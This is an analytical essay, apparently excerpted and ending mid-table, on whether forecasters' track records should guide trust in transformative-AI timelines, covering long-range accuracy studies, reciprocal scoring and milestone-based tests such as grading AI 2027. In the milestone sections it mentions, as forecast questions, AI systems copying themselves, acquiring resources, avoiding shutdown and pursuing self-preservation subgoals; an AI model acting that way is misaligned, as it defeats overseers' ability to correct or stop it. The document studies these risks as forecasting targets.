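Suppose a forecaster beat a demanding baseline on questions that were all written in advance by someone else and resolved by an outside judge, so the record could not have been cherry-picked. Many people would trust this forecaster's date for transformative AI more than a stranger's. That makes sense only if the forecaster's record reflects lasting skill rather than luck, and if that skill covers everything the date depends on and still works for events many years away. There is good evidence that forecasting skill lasts, mixed evidence that it carries over to new subjects, and very little evidence about forecasts more than five years ahead.

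### Lasting skill and new subjects

People who forecast well in one tournament tend to do well again later. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 17 superforecasters to predict ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. Another 423 people, recruited online, answered the same questions and also competed for prizes. The researchers measured errors in standard deviations relative to a group with no incentive to be accurate, so lower is better. The median superforecaster scored −0.87 and the median ordinary participant −0.53. The superforecasters also spent a median of 135 minutes on the task, compared with 41 for the ordinary participants, so good forecasters may keep doing well partly because they are willing to work harder.

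Forecasting skill carries over less reliably to new subjects. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were less accurate than specialists about AI but more accurate about climate technology. Transformative AI requires both machines that can do the work and an economy that puts them to use, so an excellent record on benchmarks shows skill at only part of the problem. Respondents to AI Digest's survey, for example, predicted benchmark scores fairly well but underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half.

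### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

The longest-running evidence comes from a side project of Tetlock's research on political experts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also did this for changes to national borders. Some forecasters specialized in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

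| Subject and range | Share of events that happened | Constant forecast | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

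The last three columns are Brier scores. As with the 2016 survey, the constant forecast gives every question the same probability, which is the share of events that happened. On 25-year forecasts, specialists in nuclear proliferation had about half less error than the constant forecast, and generalists had about a fifth less. On borders, both groups had about a third less error than the constant forecast at five years but only about an eighth less at 25, and the specialists did no better than the generalists at any range.

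Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind the two subjects may differ, since the requirements for building a bomb are much better defined than the causes of secession. The arrival date of transformative AI depends on both engineering and how societies respond to it, so forecasting it could resemble forecasting either subject.

The nuclear results show that useful forecasts 25 years ahead are possible, but they rest on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of success. They describe their study as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history", whereas AI in the 2020s has been fast-moving and turbulent.

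The forecasts for different ranges also overlap. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so anyone who predicted this in 1997 got credit at 5, 10 and 25 years. Four of the nine border changes that counted at 25 years happened within the first five. A good 25-year score may therefore depend heavily on predicting the first few years well. Forecasters of transformative AI can't get early credit in this way, because the event has not happened.

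### How quickly accuracy fades

There is more evidence about forecasts of one to five years. Muehlhauser, in notes that Open Philanthropy published with the article on long-range forecasting, describes an unpublished chart from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament. The chart shows roughly how likely forecasters were to give a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters scored close to 0.5. Superforecasters scored well above it and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Their accuracy may therefore fade slowly, but most of the project's forecasts were made only one to six months ahead.

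Tetlock's earlier project on political experts looked a little further ahead. The experts' discrimination score fell from 0.027 for forecasts of one or two years to 0.021 for forecasts of mostly three to five. By Tetlock's guide to these scores, the experts could account for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and 13% at the longer one. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, points out that the experts remained significantly better than chance. Many readers took Tetlock's later statement that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" to mean that nobody can forecast beyond five years.

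Some historical studies look worse for long-range forecasting. Tarsney cites one by Fye and colleagues, who concluded that long-term forecasts had succeeded less often than random guesses would. Muehlhauser isn't convinced by their model of random guessing. He also commissioned a follow-up study with a similar method, and some of its ratings were strange. For example, a 1975 forecast predicted which antennas three deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study rated it as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

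Tetlock and colleagues also extended their error curves beyond 25 years. They projected that soon after the 50-year mark, forecasters of border changes would do no better than someone who always says 50%, while proliferation specialists would still beat that baseline after a century. But the baseline is very weak for rare events, and the projection assumes that the world stays about as predictable as it was. Transformative AI would be one of the things most likely to break that assumption.

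### Longer questions are different questions

Forecasting platforms have far more data, but questions that run for years differ from questions that run for weeks in more than length. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav tested whether forecasts were more accurate at shorter range on Metaculus and on PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions. The result depended on what niplav compared.

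| Comparison | More accurate at short range on Metaculus? | More accurate at short range on PredictionBook? |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts together | Yes | No |
| Short questions with long ones | Unclear | No |
| Late forecasts with early ones on the same question | Yes | Yes |

Accuracy clearly fell with range only when niplav compared forecasts on the same question. Comparing different questions can hide this decline because some are harder than others. Suppose a site's short-range questions are about close votes, where each side has a 50% chance, and its long-range questions are about upheavals that each have a 10% chance. A forecaster who knows all these probabilities exactly should expect a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.25 on the short-range questions and 0.09 on the long-range ones, so the long-range forecasts would look more accurate. In the nuclear data, the long-range questions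 were harder. Few countries declared themselves nuclear powers within five years, but more did within 25, which partly explains why the scores got worse with range.

Comparing forecasts on the same question removes this problem, but the long-range questions that a platform can already score are still a biased sample. A question such as "Will this happen by 2040?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so the sample includes too many events that came sooner than expected.

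Dillon, in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, used the same two sites and found that people gave "yes" too high a probability, especially on long-range questions. If "yes" usually means that something new happens, the same bias would make forecasts of transformative AI too early. Forecasters of AI benchmarks have mostly made the opposite error, expecting too little progress. It isn't clear which error a forecast for 2050 is more likely to repeat. Dillon also found weak evidence that people improve with practice, but too many other things varied for a confident conclusion.

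### Accurate forecasters did not share a view of the long run

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to use short-range accuracy to settle disagreements about the distant future. The median expert estimated a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

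Accurate forecasters, as a group, leaned toward neither high nor low risk, but their long-run forecasts could still have been better than other people's. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 20%. Two accurate forecasters say 18% and 22%, and two inaccurate ones say 5% and 35%. Both pairs average 20%, so accuracy has no correlation with the size of the estimate. Yet the accurate pair is much closer to the truth, with an average squared error of 0.0004, compared with 0.0225 for the other pair.

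The result means that selecting the most accurate participants would have barely changed the tournament's central estimates. Tetlock found a similar pattern when he asked the 1997 forecasters about nuclear war. Proliferation specialists put its probability at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others put it at 13% and 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups nearly agreed over longer periods, at 29% and 30% for 50 years and 40% and 42% for 100 years. Favoring the specialists for their record through 2022 would therefore barely change the forecast for 2097.

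The tournament could also have missed a real link, because 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Suppose that only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck. A true correlation of 0.30 between skill and belief would then appear as

0.30 × √0.25 = 0.15

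which is right at the threshold. The questions were also poorly suited to separating people with different views of the future. The tournament's report found that the participants most and least concerned about AI risk agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.

The biggest limitation for AI timelines is that these beliefs were about risk, not arrival dates. Two people who expect transformative AI in 2035 may put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 30% because one of them trusts companies to control it, while someone who expects it in 2090 may give the same risk as someone who expects it in 2035. Most of the accuracy score also came from questions unrelated to AI. Even a strong correlation between accuracy and these beliefs would therefore have been little help in deciding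 whose date to trust.

A direct test requires scoring the same people's short-range and long-range forecasts, and the institute plans to do this by comparing accuracy on the tournament's 2024, 2030 and 2050 questions. Until then, what "good forecasters" predict depends on who selects them. Sempere notes that his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects much more technological change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did. Alexander had singled out forecasters for strong results in two successive annual contests. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that at least two of them, Samotsvety and Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but cautioned that the sample was tiny and drawn from overlapping communities.

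### A good record can depend on one event that did not happen

In Sempere's example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, whoever predicts "no change" has the best record until the catastrophe happens. Tetlock and colleagues show the same problem in real forecasts. They scored the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war against what happened and against two imaginary histories.

| History | Brier score, specialists | Brier score, others | Log score, specialists | Log score, others |
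|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | −3.21 | −2.63 |
| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | −1.45 | −1.29 |

The scores average the 10-year and 25-year forecasts. The specialists score better in actual history and worse in the other two, although their forecasts are the same in all three. We can't tell from the outcome whether they understood the risk better or were lucky. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of 25 years without a nuclear war.

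Forecasters can learn a misleading rule from a period when little changes. Sempere suggests that short-range forecasters learn that things change more slowly than people think. That rule works well for questions about the next six months, but they may go on applying it to questions about the next 30 years. They would have no warning that it was failing, because nobody can make a 30-year forecast, see the result and correct the habit more than once or twice in a career.

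Records on recent AI milestones have the opposite weakness, since they favor people who always expect rapid progress to continue. Neither kind of record includes an event like transformative AI.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some researchers have tried to score forecasts without waiting for outcomes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. One alternative is *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

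The organizer recruits people with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. For example, two teams of three might consider the chance of transformative AI by 2050. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast. The organizer then calculates both medians and pays each person more the closer their prediction was to the other team's median.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Other team's median | Squared error |
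|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, first member | 20% | 35% | 0.0225 |
| Team A, second member | 30% | 35% | 0.0025 |
| Team A, third member | 40% | 35% | 0.0025 |
| Team B, first member | 25% | 30% | 0.0025 |
| Team B, second member | 35% | 30% | 0.0025 |
| Team B, third member | 60% | 30% | 0.0900 |

The organizer can pay everyone the same day. No step requires anyone to know whether transformative AI will arrive.

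The method is supposed to produce honest forecasts because each person expects the others to try hard to find the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If I think the others will research the question carefully, my best guess about their answer is whatever my own careful research suggests.

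People rewarded for giving matching answers could settle on an inaccurate one. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody would gain by switching alone. Suppose that Anna always does the modeling, and that the others know at least one person will. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing it too, so 500 million becomes the only stable answer. This argument assumes that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same result.

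The June 2021 experiment was mainly a test of this method. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. They promised prizes to one group for the best Brier scores and to another for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and they drew the third group's winners at random. The median errors of the first two groups were almost identical, at −0.53 and −0.52, while the group with random prizes did worse, at −0.34. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts and not just the median, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring, at −0.51 compared with −0.61.

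So rewarding people for agreeing with experts can make them about as careful as rewarding them for being right. But the experiment's questions were about the following four weeks, and the experts had a record on such questions. The experiment doesn't show that the method works for events decades away, where nobody has such a record.

The 2022 tournament also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. When the institute later measured accuracy on the resolved questions, it found no such link between accuracy and beliefs about risk, so the first result may not mean that the lower estimates are more accurate. People with unusually high estimates may have overestimated how worried others were, which would have made them poor at predicting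 the group whether or not the group was right.

### The objection from shared error

Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that all the forecasters share. Karger and colleagues describe a forecaster who cares about the truth to a degree *α* and about the prize to a degree *π*. This person's best answer is a weighted average:

best answer = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π)

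If everyone's research is right on average, the two estimates coincide, and the forecaster reports an honest opinion. But suppose that most forecasters expect transformative AI in 2060 because they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. One of them notices the mistake and concludes that 2040 is more likely. If the prize matters three times as much as the truth to this forecaster, the best answer is

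(1 × 2040 + 3 × 2060) / 4 = 2055

The one person with better information hides three quarters of the correction. In the two-team example, the person who said 60% earned the least but would have the best Brier score of the six if transformative AI arrived by 2050.

Karger and colleagues reply that useful information seldom stays private in a large tournament. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They also expect people with strong records to be well calibrated, so nobody gains by assuming the others are biased. Both replies are weaker for AI. The chances aren't independent if everyone reads the same reports, and the most relevant information may be confidential within an AI company. Strong short-range records also don't show whether forecasters are unbiased over decades, which is what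 reciprocal scoring is supposed to help us find out.

Their own second study shows that forecasters can agree closely and still be inaccurate. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how many Americans COVID-19 would kill and how much 13 policies would reduce that number. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. In a survey afterward, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. But the teams' combined median forecast without any new policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and there had been nearly 317,000 deaths that year by the end of September.

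In 2022, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal, which was a shared error of the same kind. If the tournament had scored forecasts on that question by how close they were to the superforecasters' answer, someone who thought the chance was 50% would have scored best by also reporting 2%.

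## Which milestones can tell rival timelines apart

Records and scoring rules test forecasters' skill. We can also test a fast timeline against a slow one by finding a milestone that is more likely under one than the other and seeing whether it happens. If a milestone was equally likely under both, its arrival doesn't help us choose between them, however impressive it is.

### How much one result should change our trust

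Bayes' rule, which showed how little a single year without transformative AI reveals, works the same way for milestones:

new odds on the faster view = old odds × (probability the faster view gave the result / probability the slower view gave it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose we trust the two views equally at first.

| Faster view's probability | Slower view's probability | Trust in faster view if the milestone happens | If it doesn't |
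|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

Suppose we start with equal trust in the two views. In the first row the likelihood ratio for success is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so a success raises our trust in the faster view by only about three percentage points. In the second row the ratio is six. Failure at the first milestone would change our trust more than success would, but it is unlikely under both views. If we weight each outcome by the average of the two views' probabilities, the first milestone shifts our trust by five points on average and the second by 25. With equal starting trust, this average shift is always half the difference between the two probabilities, so the most useful milestones are those where the probabilities differ most.

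### Same benchmark scores, different dates

Benchmarks can be weak evidence for choosing between timelines, as AI Digest's survey about 2025 shows. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

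People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. This would have made them more accurate on Cybench, where the median forecast was too low, and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high. But ninety percent of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the later group mostly gave dates in the 2030s. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, at one point had a median of around 2031 for AGI, which would have put him in the later group.

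Lifland disagrees with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, over a much wider range of dates. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), Erdil gave a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work, and noted that most people would consider even this aggressive. In an earlier discussion, *AI Timelines*, three forecasters gave their median number of years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, said four, the researcher Ajeya Cotra said 13, and Erdil said 40.

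According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil is how informative they think benchmarks are about progress toward HLMI. In what he calls the "benchmarks and gaps" argument, Lifland first estimates when AI will master RE-Bench, the test of machine learning research. He then considers how real research is harder than the test and estimates how long AI will take to close those gaps. His endpoint is AI that makes algorithms improve about five times as fast as they otherwise would. He expects research by AI to bring subsequent advances much sooner.

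*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil sees slow progress in AI's ability to act independently, use common sense and handle routine physical tasks, and thinks most of the difficulty lies in these gaps. He expects these abilities to be harder for machines than mathematics or coding, partly because evolution took so long to produce them. He points to models that recall advanced knowledge but fail at simple tasks that depend on context. He also doubts that AI could set off runaway progress by improving its own software without matching growth in hardware. His median estimate for when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year was at least 30 to 35 years away, while his colleague Matthew Barnett said 10 to 15.

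We can write both arguments as the same sum:

years until automation = years until AI masters the benchmarks + years from then until it can do the real work

Suppose that both sides expect AI to master the benchmarks in two years, but one expects the remaining step to transformative AI to take four years and the other 20. Their dates are 16 years apart. If AI masters the benchmarks on schedule, that result was equally likely under both views (a likelihood ratio of one), so nobody has a reason to switch sides. If it does so a year early, both dates move up by about a year and the gap stays the same.

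It helps to find out which part of the sum people disagree about before choosing a milestone. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing the structure of someone else's model and filling in one's own probabilities. If Erdil did this with Lifland's argument, his estimates would presumably differ most from Lifland's on the gaps, so a milestone would have to measure progress on those gaps to tell the two forecasts apart.

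### A search for questions that would settle a dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked systematically for questions of this kind, although it studied a dispute about the risk from AI, not its arrival date. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven "concerned" participants, chosen from AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, worked with eleven "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters.

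The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Much of this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since the median skeptic put in 80 hours and each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

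The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, nearly all to be answered by 2030. Participants spent up to ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, and in 49 of the 121 pairs, this question, in its quick or in-depth version, was expected to reduce disagreement the most.

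The median pair, who appear under the aliases Yael and Blake, show how the researchers calculated the expected change.

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptic) | Gap in risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" on METR's finding | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Risk estimate now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| Risk estimate after a "yes" | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| Risk estimate after a "no" | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

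A "yes" would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A "no" would narrow it. To weight the two outcomes, the researchers combined the pair's probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds:

combined odds = √(0.315/0.685 × 0.15/0.85) ≈ 0.285

combined probability = 0.285 / 1.285 ≈ 22.2%

expected gap = 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

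The gap should therefore shrink by about one point, or 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35% because they measure disagreement on a scale that also takes account of ratios, so that the difference between 0.1% and 1% counts for more. For two estimates *p* and *q*, it works out as

disagreement = (p − q) × log₁₀ { [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)] }

On this scale, the pair's expected disagreement falls from 0.493 to 0.466.

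The expected convergence depends on Yael and Blake disagreeing about what METR will find. The expected gap between them stays at 22.7 points if we use Yael's 31.5% for the chance of a "yes", but falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. Yael expects, on average, to be about as worried after the result as before it, so only someone who thinks Yael overestimates the chance of a "yes" can expect the two to converge.

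Five percent is low, but the Forecasting Research Institute argues that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to find a single question that would settle the matter, because if one existed, they would already disagree less. The answers to several questions together might reduce the disagreement more, but the institute didn't ask participants how they would respond to combinations of results, so we can't tell by how much.

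The 5% doesn't measure how much a milestone would narrow the gap between two forecast arrival dates. The groups gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics. They disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. People who agree on when transformative AI will arrive can still disagree about how dangerous it is, so a question that resolves one dispute may not help resolve the other.

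### Which group's forecasts would each result favor?

The project's probabilities can still show which milestones distinguish between two groups with different views of AI. The last two columns below are calculated by applying the likelihood ratio to the groups' median forecasts, starting from equal trust in each group.

| Event | Concerned | Skeptics | Trust in concerned group if yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
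| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities by 2030 | 25% | 1% | 96% | 43% |
| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI pursuing subgoals such as self-preservation by 2030 | 65% | 14% | 82% | 29% |
| AI assembles a complex model car from written instructions by 2030 | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| US economy grows at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 71% | 45% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030 | 65% | 70% | 48% | 54% |
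| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030 | 10% | 20% | 33% | 53% |
| World output rises more than 15% above its previous peak in one year by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 96% | 37% |

The medians come from at most eleven people per group, who had only ten minutes for most of the questions, so small differences mean little. But the two groups gave almost the same probability on the coding question, which shows that a much-discussed milestone can be useless for choosing between camps.

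The mathematics question should resolve "yes", since its list included the Millennium Prize Problems, one of which AI has now solved. The skeptics had given this outcome twice the probability that the group most concerned about AI had, so the result lowers our trust in the concerned group from 50% to 33%. Neither group did well, and the likelihood ratio measures only how they did relative to each other.

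The question about subgoals separates the two groups well, so its answer could show which group forecasts better. But the median participant on each side said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of the risk. One participant thought such behavior would be easy to demonstrate, and another complained that the result depended entirely on who was judging.

The question about world output comes closest to a timeline forecast. Answers ranged from 15% to 75% among the concerned and from 0.1% to 11.2% among the skeptics, with no overlap. It would be an excellent test of the two groups' views on economic transformation, but it would mean waiting until 2070. The result would also probably widen their disagreement about risk. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no effect. Some thought it would show that people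 could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on the way.

### Building questions backward from the final event

Most forecasting questions are popular because their subjects are interesting, and few people check whether the answers would help predict anything else. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a method that starts from the final event. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that each make the final event more or less likely. In interviews, the researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked each person for an event at a nearer date, often 2030, that was at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. The interviewee gave a new probability of extinction, assuming the event had happened,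 and repeated the process for later dates.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how the answer would change their view of the final event. The result is the question's value of information, the amount by which someone expects the answer to change their mind. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show certain dangerous abilities by 2030. Her estimate would be 28% if it did and 15.7% if it didn't:

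average change = 0.35 × (28 − 20) + 0.65 × (20 − 15.7) ≈ 5.6 points

Both studies used a logarithmic version of this calculation and expressed the result as a percentage of what the person would gain from learning for certain whether the final event will happen.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The best interview question scored 6.34% of the maximum, and the best platform question scored 0.28%. A platform question about when machines would match human intelligence scored 0.14%.

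The comparison is encouraging, but the same eight people rated everything, all were skeptical about AI risk, and some of their judgments took no more than a minute. The method also takes a lot of work, requiring an hour-long interview and a lot of writing to produce a handful of questions. Value of information measures how people *expect* to change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues propose checking in 2030 whether they do.

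Forecasters could use the same method with the arrival of transformative AI by a given date as the final event. For instance, a forecaster who gives transformative AI a 30% chance by 2040 might name a milestone for 2028 that they consider 40% likely and that would raise their estimate to 50%. If the milestone is missed, their estimate would have to fall to about 17%, since 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 17% ≈ 30%. If a second forecaster fills in the same tree, and both would raise their estimates after a success but disagree about whether it will happen, the result will give them some evidence by 2028 about whose timeline to believe.

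### What makes a milestone useful

A good milestone for choosing between timelines is one for which they give different forecasts. It should also resolve soon enough for people to act on the answer, and measure something close to the final event. The last two requirements conflict. For the median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration, the question about world output in 2070 had 8.93% of the maximum value of information, while the best question resolving by 2030 had 2.43%.

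The milestone should also be hard to game, and both sides have to accept the decision on whether it was met. For each group, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. One such question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The answer would matter a great deal to the concerned group, but most skeptics said they would ignore it, and for the median pair it would increase expected disagreement by about 10%.

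Several milestones can test rival timelines better than one, but only if they don't all depend on the same advance. Three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 favoring the faster view, would raise our confidence in that view from 50% to 77%. If one new model produces all three, and each view would have expected the other two after seeing the first, our confidence should rise only to 60%.

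**Benchmark scores** are precise and resolve quickly, but they do poorly on most other criteria. Companies tune their models to well-known tests, and some employees work specifically on raising SWE-bench scores. Epoch AI notes that a model can sometimes guess a FrontierMath answer from an informal argument without solving the problem properly. RE-Bench tasks give quick feedback and involve little parallel work, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. People on Erdil's side expect high scores on such tests and don't think they mean much. A surprisingly low score would be more informative, because Lifland's argument assumes that AI must master the benchmarks before it can start closing the gaps.

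METR's **time horizon** has no ceiling, so it can separate fast and slow trends for longer. Starting from three hours, it would reach 24 hours after a year if it doubled every four months, and just under ten if it doubled every seven. It is a good test of disagreements about how quickly AI is improving, but a weaker test of Erdil's view, since the time horizon could keep growing while AI's performance in ordinary jobs falls further behind.

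**Revenue** is closer to real work than a benchmark is, because customers must find AI useful enough to pay for it. It is also harder to game, though a company can inflate its annualized figure by choosing a good month. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study rated revenue from deep learning as their third most informative question, with 1.68% of the maximum. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue, and Epoch AI suggests that AI may be becoming useful faster than people with either short or long timelines predicted. If so, the result doesn't favor either side much, because a result that surprises both sides equally has a likelihood ratio of one. Epoch AI's comparison of the two timeline groups covered only benchmarks, so we don't know whether they disagreed about revenue.

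Revenue should become a better test as it grows, because people with rival timelines might agree about revenue in 2027 but disagree sharply about 2030. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year in July 2026 tripled annually, it would reach $8.1 trillion a year by July 2030, or around 7% of the world's present output. Someone who expects people to do most remote work until the 2040s would probably have to predict that growth will slow before July 2030, while someone with Lifland's dates wouldn't.

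A **measured speed-up of AI research** is the closest of the four to the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil. Lifland's early dates depend on AI accelerating its own development, and Erdil doubts that this can go very far without more hardware. But the measure needs a careful definition, because faster coding does not make all research equally faster. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

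overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast, the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. To reach the fivefold speed-up in Lifland's argument, AI would have to accelerate more than 80% of the work, no matter how fast it was at each task. A large overall speed-up would therefore be strong evidence that AI had closed many of the gaps between benchmarks and real research, which the two sides disagree about.

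The main difficulty is getting a figure that both sides would trust. METR published a speed-up estimate in 2026, but AI companies hold most of the relevant data and have reasons to influence how fast they appear to be moving. Employees' impressions of their own productivity may also be wrong. A fair test would define the speed-up in advance and give an outside evaluator access to the companies' records. This would still test only part of Erdil's view, because AI could make software research five times as fast and still be poor at the physical and routine work that he expects will take decades to automate.

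## Comparing events with a scenario's or a model's intermediate predictions

Some forecasters have published a dated path to transformative AI, with predictions every few months, so that anyone can check the early predictions without waiting for the final one. The best-tested example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, has compared it with events three times. It found that AI was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace in February 2026 and at 70–90% in August. In November it found that AI was five months ahead of the scenario on one important measure.

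### Turning a scenario into a speed

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) sets out a method with four steps. First, write a detailed path. Second, wait. Third, check whether events are roughly following the path and, if they are, estimate how fast they are moving along it. Fourth, make the rest of the path correspondingly faster or slower. The speed is a ratio:

pace = time the scenario allowed for reaching a level / time it actually took

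A pace of 1 is on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 is half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out on April 3, 2025, and $500 billion in October. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June. If we use the end of June and the middle of October, the rise took 88 days in the scenario and 195 in reality, so the real pace was 88/195, or 45%, of the scenario's. The project's own figure was 44%. The result depends heavily on the days we pick: June 1 and October 31 would give 28%, while June 30 and October 1 would give 49%.

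Stretching the rest of the path takes one more line:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

In the scenario, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence takes all of 2027, beginning 21 months after publication and ending after 33. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, and end after 51, in June 2029. The project gives the same range, late 2027 to mid-2029. It then moves this range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expects growth in training compute and the human workforce to slow.

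### The first grading

The February grading covers predictions about 2025. The pace in the table's first row is calculated from the scores.

| Measure | Scenario | Actual | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
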